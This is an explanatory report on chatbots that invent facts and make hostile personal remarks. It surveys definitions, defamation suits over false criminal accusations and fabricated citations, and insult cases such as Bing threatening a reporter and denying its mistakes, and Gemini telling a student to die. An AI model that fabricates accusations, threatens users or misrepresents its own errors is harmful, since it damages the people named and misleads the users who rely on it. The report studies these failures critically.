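# Confabulation and inappropriate personal remarks by chatbots: evidence, causes and remedies

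## What the two faults are and how a chatbot produces a sentence

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and their rivals all run on language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. The chatbot uses these probabilities to choose its reply piece by piece. The replies are fluent and often correct, but chatbots sometimes state invented information as fact, and sometimes insult or belittle a person who did nothing to invite it.

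*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) gives an example of invention. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores, the animals that feed on dead matter, and then asked it for a citation. The model cited a paper that does not exist and summarised it. An example of the other fault would be a chatbot that gives a user sensible advice on a job application, then adds that somebody this lazy should not expect an interview. The user did not want their character judged, and nothing in the conversation suggested laziness.

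The invented paper is a *confabulation*, a false or baseless statement that fills a gap in knowledge and that the speaker presents as fact without intending to deceive. The more common term is *hallucination*, which covers almost any plausible but false output from an AI model. The comment about laziness is an *inappropriate personal remark*, an uncalled-for or baseless judgment of a person's worth, looks, character or state of mind.

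### A word from the memory clinic

"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and clinicians use it for a symptom of memory disorder. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a patient with damage to the frontal part of the brain. Henry said correctly that he was married and had four children, but when asked how long he had been married, he said four months instead of 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, which was also false. Henry believed all of his answers. This is called "honest lying", a phrase that *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats in its comparison of patients and language models.

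Henry's confabulation is *provoked*, meaning that questions set it off. Other patients confabulate spontaneously and act on their false beliefs. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst aneurysm, who was convinced that she worked at the clinic and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients. A chatbot's inventions look more like Henry's, since they nearly always come in response to a prompt.

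Most confabulations are ordinary in content. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reports that bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of confabulations in the studies that classified them. More often the patient mistakes a habit for a particular event, and a listener who does not know the patient's life cannot tell the result from a real memory. One man, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital only to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed he was unwell too. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. The paper on detritivores also looks real until somebody searches for it.

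Healthy people confabulate too, especially about their own reasons. Bortolotti retells an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair most often, but they explained their choice by mentioning softness or colour, never position. Bortolotti faults such explanations for being unsupported, not for being false, because a person without access to the evidence can still be right by accident. This is why the definition above reads "false *or baseless*", and why a chatbot that guesses a stranger's birthday has confabulated whether or not the guess is right.

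The clinical comparison is limited, though, because confabulating patients do not fill every gap in their memory. Dalla Barba and La Corte note that when an examiner asks what they did on 13 March 1985, they answer "I don't know", as anyone would. They therefore reject an old theory that patients invent memories to avoid the embarrassment of having none. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, a study of 16 amnesic patients, used trick questions about things that do not exist, and the patients who confabulated were no more likely than the others to answer them. A model that cites a non-existent paper has done something these patients mostly avoid. De Boer and colleagues, who are psychiatric researchers, see the likeness in observable behaviour and not in mechanism, because a language model has no memory of past episodes to lose.

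*Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) prefers "confabulation" because a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. It makes things up, which is what "confabulation" describes. The paper concedes that fewer people understand the word. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) adds that the term is kinder to people with mental illness and implies no malice, but also notes that both terms come from psychiatry and invite readers to picture the program as a person. "Hallucination" remains standard in the technical literature, so this report keeps it where a source uses it.

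### Lies, errors and bullshit

A liar says something he doesn't believe in order to mislead. Henry does not, which is why the definition of confabulation excludes lying. Plain error is harder to separate from confabulation. If a model repeats a popular misconception because its training text was full of it, de Boer and colleagues call the model misinformed rather than confabulating, because it had learned something false and had no gap to fill. Mistakes in reasoning are a different kind of failure. Berberette and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 for two times the derivative of 3x² and got 12 instead of 12x. The model made a calculation error and had no missing fact to cover. All these failures can look alike to someone reading a single reply.

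In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter ignores it and wants only to make an impression. Henry is not a bullshitter either, because he is trying to get the facts of his life right. Whether the term fits a language model depends on whether a program can care, or fail to care, about anything. "Confabulation" assumes less, because it describes the support behind a statement and rules out a plan to deceive, but implies nothing else about the speaker's attitude.

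### From probabilities to a sentence

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers feed it a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, or internal numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The text includes true statements, false ones, fiction and abuse, and the model is trained to predict all of them.

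To write, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Picking the token is called *sampling*, and it usually involves chance. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10% (invented figures, with each city treated as one token). Over many runs, about three in ten answers will be Sydney, and they will be as fluent as the correct one. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three cities come out at about 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. It would then always answer Canberra in this example, but if training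 had made Sydney the most likely token, it would always give that wrong answer. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model's answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so through *post-training*. They train it on example conversations, collect ratings of its replies from people or other models, and adjust its parameters again to make highly rated replies more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training largely determines how a chatbot responds to users, including how readily it declines a question or says that it does not know the answer.

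After training, the system prompt and the conversation also shape a reply. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the company operating the chatbot can place ahead of the user's first message. The conversation matters because the model computes each new token from all the text so far that fits into its input, including its own earlier replies. Post-training, the system prompt and the conversation together produce a *persona*, a character with fairly stable traits and manner, such as a patient tutor or a sarcastic friend. Many current chatbots also run a web search or write out some reasoning before they answer. They still produce the answer token by token, and the basic loop has no separate step that checks whether a sentence is true or considers who will read it.

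### Rival meanings of "confabulation"

Because sampling involves chance, a researcher can ask the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) bases its definition of "confabulation" on this, using the term only for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the chance process. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly said that the cancer drug sotorasib targets the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes wrongly said G12D. The definition excludes models that are consistently wrong because they learned from bad data, that "lie" in pursuit of a reward, or that reason badly in a systematic way.

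Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, make the distinction almost the other way round. They start with a question that the model gets wrong, then reword it, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings, without adding hints. If the model is right under at least one of these conditions, it had the knowledge, and they call the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from people answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If the model is wrong under every condition and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If it is never right but expresses uncertainty at least once, they class the question as expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination.

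By this test, the sotorasib answer, which the *Nature* paper uses as an example of confabulation, is a semantic illusion. The two papers share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford, so the disagreement is not between rival schools.

A third usage depends on the answer's content. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reserves "confabulation" for answers outside the range of plausible replies, such as those with invented institutions, redefined terms or made-up mechanisms. It treats a wrong city offered as a capital as a factual error within the right frame. The question about Australia shows how much the three usages differ.

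| Answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Marín |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney at first, Canberra on some later runs | confabulation | semantic illusion | factual error |
| Sydney, Melbourne or Perth, never Canberra | confabulation | confabulation | factual error |
| Sydney every time, under every wording | not a confabulation | confabulation | factual error |

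Sui and colleagues define confabulation as an impulse towards storytelling that may have benefits. In three collections of dialogue, they found that hallucinated replies scored higher than truthful ones on a 0-to-1 measure of how story-like a text is. The difference was clear in one collection (0.62 against 0.52) and slight in another (0.655 against 0.638).

Researchers also use "hallucination" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

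Both repeat-the-question tests are useful, but neither detects a gap in knowledge directly. A model that is much more likely to give one invented answer than any other will repeat it on every run, so the test that Farquhar and colleagues use will not flag the answer as a confabulation. The rewording test can make the opposite error by counting a lucky guess as knowledge. On a yes-or-no question, a model guessing at random has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being right at least once in ten rewordings. Kim and colleagues used open trivia questions, where luck matters much less. They also warn that their labels depend on how many rewordings one tries. A further rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so their count of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of answers the model cannot reach.

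From here on, "confabulation" has the broad clinical sense of a false or baseless statement that fills a gap and passes as fact, whether or not it changes from run to run. "Semantic illusion" keeps the meaning that Kim and colleagues gave it. Where an experiment depends on a narrower sense of confabulation, that sense is specified.

### What counts as a personal remark

No comparable technical literature defines inappropriate personal remarks, so this report follows ordinary usage. The term covers insults ("you are stupid"), contempt ("people like you are a waste of time"), threats, unwanted comments about someone's body or sexuality, and unrequested diagnoses. A threat is not strictly a judgment, but it is included because it implies that the person deserves harm. The target may be the user or someone who has never used the chatbot.

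Honest criticism differs from an inappropriate personal remark because it has a basis the person can inspect and serves something they want. "The argument in your second paragraph is circular" is criticism, while "You obviously cannot think" is a personal remark. Telling a student "You write like someone who has not read the book" could be either, depending on the essay and the request. It is harsh but fair if the essay gets the plot wrong and the student asked for blunt feedback. It is uncalled for if the student wanted a spelling check, and baseless as well if the essay gets the plot right.

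A roast, meaning comic insults made on request, is acceptable when the target has agreed to it. A user who uploads a selfie and asks for a roast has little reason to complain about a joke on their haircut, unless the jokes continue after they ask the chatbot to stop. But a user cannot consent on behalf of an absent colleague, so a cruel line about the colleague's weight is an inappropriate remark even if the user asked for it.

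Diagnosis is the most awkward case. Suppose a user mentions four nights without sleep and a sudden plan to sell the house. A chatbot that replies "You are manic" is judging the user's state of mind from two facts and no examination. The user didn't request the reply "Going without sleep and making sudden big plans can be signs of illness, and a doctor should hear about this today" either, but it is based on what the user reported and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor, and saying nothing might be worse. "Uncalled-for" therefore has to mean both unrequested and without a good reason, and nobody can apply that test to a sentence without seeing the conversation it came from.

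### Why study them together

A chatbot might state that a named official took bribes when she did not. The claim is a confabulation and also a baseless judgment of her character. A person about to say such a thing would normally stop to ask whether it is true and whether it is appropriate to say, and the risk of losing a friend or being sued would make them consider both questions more carefully. The loop that produces a chatbot's sentence includes neither question unless training or added software supplies a substitute.

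Other evidence also hints at a link between the two faults. Dalla Barba and La Corte note that patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that is often damaged in people who confabulate, lose inhibition in their behaviour generally, not only in memory. The parallel is loose, because confabulation also follows damage to more than 20 other areas. For evidence from software, de Boer and colleagues cite an analysis of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, which occasionally inserts words that nobody spoke. The analysis found explicit harm, such as violence, sexual innuendo or offensive references to groups, in 38% of those insertions. Whisper has no conversation partner, so the harmful content can't come from resentment towards one, and de Boer and colleagues trace it to regularities in the training data.

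Yet the two faults also occur separately. The paper on detritivores involved no insult, and a chatbot can hurt a user with an accurate comment about their looks. A shared cause is a hypothesis, and making a model more truthful may not make it kinder.

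## Reported cases: false statements about real people

In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, north of Melbourne, that according to ChatGPT he had served time in prison for bribery. Hood had once worked for Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank and at the centre of a foreign bribery case. ChatGPT correctly linked him to the company and the scandal but got his role wrong. His lawyers say that he was the person who reported the bribes and that he was never charged, as Prakash reported in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (2023).

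In late March 2023 Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error or face what would have been the first known defamation suit over ChatGPT's answers. Hood never sued. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026), a survey of such disputes by a retired Texas judge, gives his reasons. A newer version of ChatGPT described his role correctly, and press coverage had made the truth known. A suit would also have been expensive, and he would have had to prove how many people had seen the false claim. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), adds that the older version of ChatGPT returned an error message when users asked about him. OpenAI had apparently corrected one version and blocked the subject in the other.

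Unlike Hood, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, had no connection to a real scandal. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had been sentenced to 21 years. It placed the crime at a pond near the family's home in December 2020. No such crime took place, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the story is close to the real one. These details come from the complaint that noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, filed for him with Norway's data protection authority.

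Defamation normally requires that someone other than the victim received the statement, but Holmen had typed the question himself. The complaint relies instead on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which Norway also applies. The article requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI's terms warn that answers may not accurately reflect real people, which noyb treats as an admission that ChatGPT cannot meet the legal standard.

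By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about a person. The murder story had stopped appearing, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement published with the complaint. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model would still produce it without the search. In an earlier dispute, over a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could block data in response to certain prompts but could not correct it. The false biography came from parameters that the model uses for every other answer, so an engineer could not edit it like a database entry.

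### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights commentator, pursued his claim to a judgment. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had given. When Riehl kept asking, it produced a summary in which the foundation was suing Walters, supposedly its treasurer and chief financial officer, for embezzling its money. Walters had held neither post, and the real lawsuit did not mention him. Riehl asked for the passage about Walters and then for the whole document, and ChatGPT invented both, including a wrong case number.

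Riehl was unusually well placed to catch the error because he sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the real complaint. He established within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence already gathered, without a trial.

To win a defamation case under American law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault to some degree, and harmed their reputation. Nobody disputed that the statement about Walters was false, but he lost on three other independent grounds, as Tedone explains in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (2026).

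The court first decided that a reasonable person in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer to state "actual facts". *Defamation in the AI Era* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the circumstances behind this decision. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not read the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms warned of errors, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes wrote pure fiction, and he had the real complaint to compare with the answer. The court held that the answer had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not in the end believe it.

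Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it was negligent to release a program known to invent things. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Negligence means falling short of what a reasonable publisher would do, and Walters had offered no evidence of what that was. As a public figure, he also had to meet a stricter test called *actual malice*, which requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ill will is not part of the test. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut the testimony.

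Damages were the weakest part of Walters's case. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman), a commentary that quotes the order at length, reports that he conceded under questioning that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Courts can sometimes presume damage without proof, but Walters had admitted there was none, and he would again have needed to prove actual malice because the subject was a matter of public concern.

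Walters's suit against OpenAI is a poor test of the law because he suffered no loss and the reader, Riehl, was not fooled. Goldman thinks Walters should never have sued, but he worries that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, nobody can win one. He also notes that the court measured OpenAI against an industry standard that OpenAI, because of its size, more or less sets. Browning objects to the emphasis on Riehl, because most readers would not have known the lawsuit he asked ChatGPT about. He adds that newspapers are not excused for printing a libel just because everybody knows they make mistakes.

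Tedone suggests that a similar claim might also fail in England, though perhaps for a different reason. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm, which is hard to prove when the only reader recognised the statement as false. As of 15 November 2026, 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal by Walters.

### Starbuck against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies, alleging that they knew their chatbots were making false statements about him and let them continue. No court has yet tested his allegations. In August 2024 a user of X posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot linked Starbuck to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day. He alerted Meta's executives as soon as he saw the post, and his lawyer sent a formal demand to stop. He alleges that a week later the chatbot was also stating that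 he had filmed inside the Capitol and shared the footage. In late August Meta's lawyers told Starbuck's lawyers that the company had taken action and considered the matter closed. He alleges that the chatbot was still referring to photos and videos of him at the riot in December, and that by April 2025 it was referring to a guilty plea.

Starbuck sued Meta that month and settled in August 2025. The financial terms are secret, but Meta agreed to take him on as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The settlement did not resolve the legal questions.

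Starbuck's suit against Google, filed in Delaware in October 2025, concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record, a shooting and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of them is true. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesperson said that the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that the company had addressed them in 2023, but all 22 alleged statements date from 2025. Starbuck complained publicly about Bard in 2023, and he says he also sent Google's legal department two letters in the two weeks before the first statement.

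On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At that stage neither side has produced evidence, and a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask whether he could conceivably win. Adams rejected three arguments from Google under that standard.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. He had described, but not named, two people who approached him about things they had read. He also relied on a figure from Google's chatbot, which he said had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe the chatbot about this figure while disbelieving what it said about him. Adams allowed the figure because it was at least possible that the system kept such a count. But a language model has no access to other people's conversations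 unless its operator provides it, so the figure may itself be a confabulation. The same is true of another "admission" in his complaint, that Google had deliberately engineered the system to damage its political opponents.

Google also denied actual malice. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must eventually prove that the particular people responsible for the publication knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. Adams had not seen the two letters to Google's legal department, but she held that they might have listed the false statements and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. She ruled that this possibility was enough for now. On harm, she found Starbuck's account of his fear of a violent attack sufficient under the law of both Delaware and Tennessee, where he lives.

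Google's lawyers relied on the Walters decision, but Adams explained why it did not help them. The Georgia court had evidence of which warnings Riehl received, whereas Adams had no evidence of what Google's warnings said or who saw them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Adams did not rule that disclaimers are useless, that anyone at Google acted with malice, or that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. Google had accepted the last point for the purposes of the motion. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Benesch, 2026), a law firm's note from the month before, had predicted that courts would probably keep finding that users should have known the output might be wrong. Adams would not assume this without evidence, which weakens the prediction but does not refute it.

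### AI Overviews and other companies' chatbots

Google also shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, in its search results. Readers may not have chosen to consult a chatbot, and the links beside the text look like references. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River alleges that the cited pages did not support the claim, and that customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. It seeks $110 million to $210 million in damages.

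A federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The decision did not address the defamation claim, and 報新聞 had found no ruling on that claim by mid-November.

James Keene alleges in a defamation suit that Google's overviews kept making false claims about him after he complained. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became *Black Bird*, an Apple TV series in which a prisoner befriends a suspected serial killer to get a confession. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post based on the court papers, describes his allegations. In May 2025 an overview stated that he was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and a later one stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.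 He complained twice that month, and he says Google apologised privately for an unknown error. In June 2026 an overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence. Others that September called him a drug kingpin and added a weapons conspiracy to his record, although he says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. The life sentence may be that of the man he befriended, but nobody has established how the error arose.

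Google argued that the overviews were starting points for research and carried a notice that AI can make mistakes. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September that the claim could go forward. Judge Thomas Durkin treated whether any disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. He also treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must therefore prove actual malice. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, and Google had not answered it when Bot Mutiny described it the next day.

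A German court held Google responsible for false statements in an AI-generated search overview. When people searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview said the company had a reputation for dubious practices, such as subscription traps. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, the overview had confused the publishers with other firms, and the court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. ASIS International (2026) reports that the publishers had already sent a cease-and-desist letter but got no correction.

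Search engines usually have some protection against defamation claims because they direct users to pages that other people wrote. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for information that someone else provides. Browning argues that Section 230 cannot cover a program that writes an accusation its source pages do not contain. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, so the question did not arise there.

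In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger travelling after his grandmother's death had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. Unlike Walters, he had believed the answer and could show what it cost him. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the program may not have been a language model.

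### Patterns in the errors

Holmen is the clearest example of a person about whom little public information exists. He has never held public office or been in the news, but ChatGPT still produced a biography of him. Fame offers only limited protection, because a model can have plenty of information about a person and still lack the fact that a user asks for. Walters claims 1.2 million listeners for each quarter-hour of his programme, but ChatGPT lacked the text of one recent lawsuit, which it could not open and which was too new to be in its training data.

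Similar names cause a different kind of error. Jeffery Battle is an American aerospace lecturer and air force veteran. Jeffrey Leon Battle went to prison after trying to join the Taliban. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing produced a summary that listed the lecturer's degrees and then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The summary combined true statements about two different men. Browning calls this libel by juxtaposition and distinguishes it from invention, omission of a crucial fact, and misquotation. The case of the programmer Scott Shambaugh, in the next section, also involves misquotation. The lecturer sued Microsoft for $25 million. In October 2024 a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration because the terms of his Microsoft account required it.

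Several people did have a connection to a crime, but the chatbot got their role wrong. Hood reported the bribery. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a veteran court reporter whom a chatbot described as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered. Articles about a crime name the culprit, the witnesses and sometimes the reporter within a few lines of each other. A model that had learned which names occur with which crime, but not who did what, would make this sort of mistake. This explanation fits the cases, but none of them is a test of it.

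Chatbots also invent evidence for their false accusations. In 2023 ChatGPT told a law professor researching sexual harassment in universities that his colleague Jonathan Turley had harassed students on a trip to Alaska. It cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article that did not exist. The trip never happened either, and Turley had never taught at Georgetown, the university ChatGPT named. A reader who doubts an accusation and asks the chatbot for proof may get more fabricated material, as Riehl did when he asked for the text of the lawsuit. He learned the accusation was false by checking with the foundation. False attribution can also harm the supposed source. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had credited it with an interview that never took place.

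If the plaintiffs' accounts are right, corrections often fail to last. Battle says that the false summary disappeared from Bing several times and then reappeared under other addresses. The false claim about Keene's life sentence returned about a year after Google apologised for it. A filter that catches one wording can miss another, and because sampling involves chance, the same question can get a correct answer one day and a false one the next. The fix came with a new version of ChatGPT for Hood and with web search for Holmen.

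### Why court records give no error rate

Some of these statements were indisputably false. OpenAI told the Georgia court that ChatGPT had given Riehl "obviously erroneous information". Harm is harder to establish. Wolf River's cancelled contracts would be the most concrete loss, but they remain an allegation, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. None of the five disputes that 報新聞 checked in November 2026 (Hood, Walters, Wolf River and Starbuck's two suits) had ended with a court awarding damages.

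These cases do not show how often chatbots make such statements. A case enters the record only if the person discovers what a chatbot says about them, keeps a copy and interests a lawyer or a journalist. Hood heard from members of the public, and Holmen happened to ask about himself. Most replies go to a single reader, so false ones are easily missed, while accurate ones do not lead to lawsuits. Prompts also affect what a chatbot says. Riehl got his false summary only after repeated requests, and Google suggests that manipulative prompts produced the "admissions" in Starbuck's complaint. To measure a rate, researchers have to ask a model the same questions about many people and count the errors, as the audits in a later section do.

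The records also contain little evidence about causes. They include what the chatbot wrote, but seldom the training text or settings behind it, and the company may have replaced the model since. Meta settled, and Microsoft moved its dispute into arbitration, before either had to explain in open court what went wrong. ChatGPT's story about Holmen included his real hometown and three sons, which suggests that it had some information about him, but heise online calls the reason for the murder story completely unclear. Starbuck's suit against Google now moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and Google's engineers may have to explain how the 22 statements arose.

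## Reported cases: insults and hostile judgments

Chatbot insults rarely end up in court, unlike some false accusations, because a judge cannot test "you are ugly" as a statement of fact. The evidence for insults comes mainly from screenshots, shared conversations, reporters' accounts and company apologies. Four cases between 2023 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare what led up to each remark and how those responsible explained it.

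### Bing Chat and Matt O'Brien

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to people on a waiting list. *Is Bing too belligerent* (Associated Press, 2023) describes a long conversation between the chatbot and an early tester, the news agency's technology reporter Matt O'Brien. The chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them, and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When O'Brien asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

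O'Brien told NPR, the American public radio network, that the chatbot had also criticised his hair, teeth, skin and posture, and called him both "slight" and "overweight" (Allyn, 2023, *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*). The contradiction suggests that the program was stringing together common insults rather than describing anyone. Allyn adds that the hostility began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut down the chatbot because of its inaccuracies.

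The chatbot was friendlier to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* but still made a baseless judgment about his marriage. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's original name for it, and said that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love.

Microsoft gave two explanations in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions, though Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not encounter it.

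Neither explanation fully fits O'Brien's case. The Associated Press got defensive replies after only a handful of questions about past mistakes. The tone of O'Brien's questions was critical, but neither published account shows him writing anything like the abuse he received.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that Bing's training data included hostile conversations from sites such as Reddit and 4chan. Microsoft would not discuss the data. Narayanan pointed out that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying technology, had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output, and he blamed Microsoft for removing such safeguards. ChatGPT was much less likely to insult people, so using a language model cannot by itself explain Bing's behaviour.

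*Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) links to an earlier warning, a forum post of 23 November 2022 in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Microsoft had tested a prototype in India, but it is unclear how much the company knew about the aggressive replies.

Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns (a question and a reply each) and users to 50 turns a day. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text from the model's input. Only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. Microsoft then raised the limit to six turns and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* describes later increases to ten turns and then 15, the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began.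 Microsoft was making other changes every day, so the return to longer conversations does not show which change helped.

The Associated Press also saw Bing produce a toxic answer, erase it within seconds, and offer a fun fact about a cereal mascot. A separate filter that checked text after it appeared would explain this, though Microsoft did not confirm using one. Microsoft did not reply to the news agency's request for comment. The chatbot replied that it did not recall the conversation and, with no record of it to judge from, that comparing someone to Hitler sounded "very extreme and unlikely".

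### Gemini and the homework questions

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties older adults face. According to Morales, in *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, Reddy had sent about 20 prompts, none about death or his own worth. The last included true-or-false questions copied from a quiz, one about whether people's social networks expand as they begin to age. Gemini's reply addressed him as "human", called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended "Please die. Please."

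Reddy told CBS News that he had used Gemini several times before without trouble. His sister, who was sitting next to him, worried about what the message might do to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm. In a statement printed in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. The reply made no sense as an answer to a quiz, but its meaning was clear. Google did not say what caused the reply.

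Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reports that the company also called the reply an isolated incident specific to that conversation, and said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing it. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* (2024) describes people who had already continued it. One answered "But I don't want to" and received draft replies saying that their death would be best for everyone. Another found that such replies appeared "pretty often" when the prompt ended with a blank space, and that waiting a while or switching accounts stopped them.

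If these reports are accurate, abusive replies were fairly likely once Gemini had this conversation as input. But the conversation these users continued already included Gemini's original abusive message, so their results help explain only the abuse that followed it.

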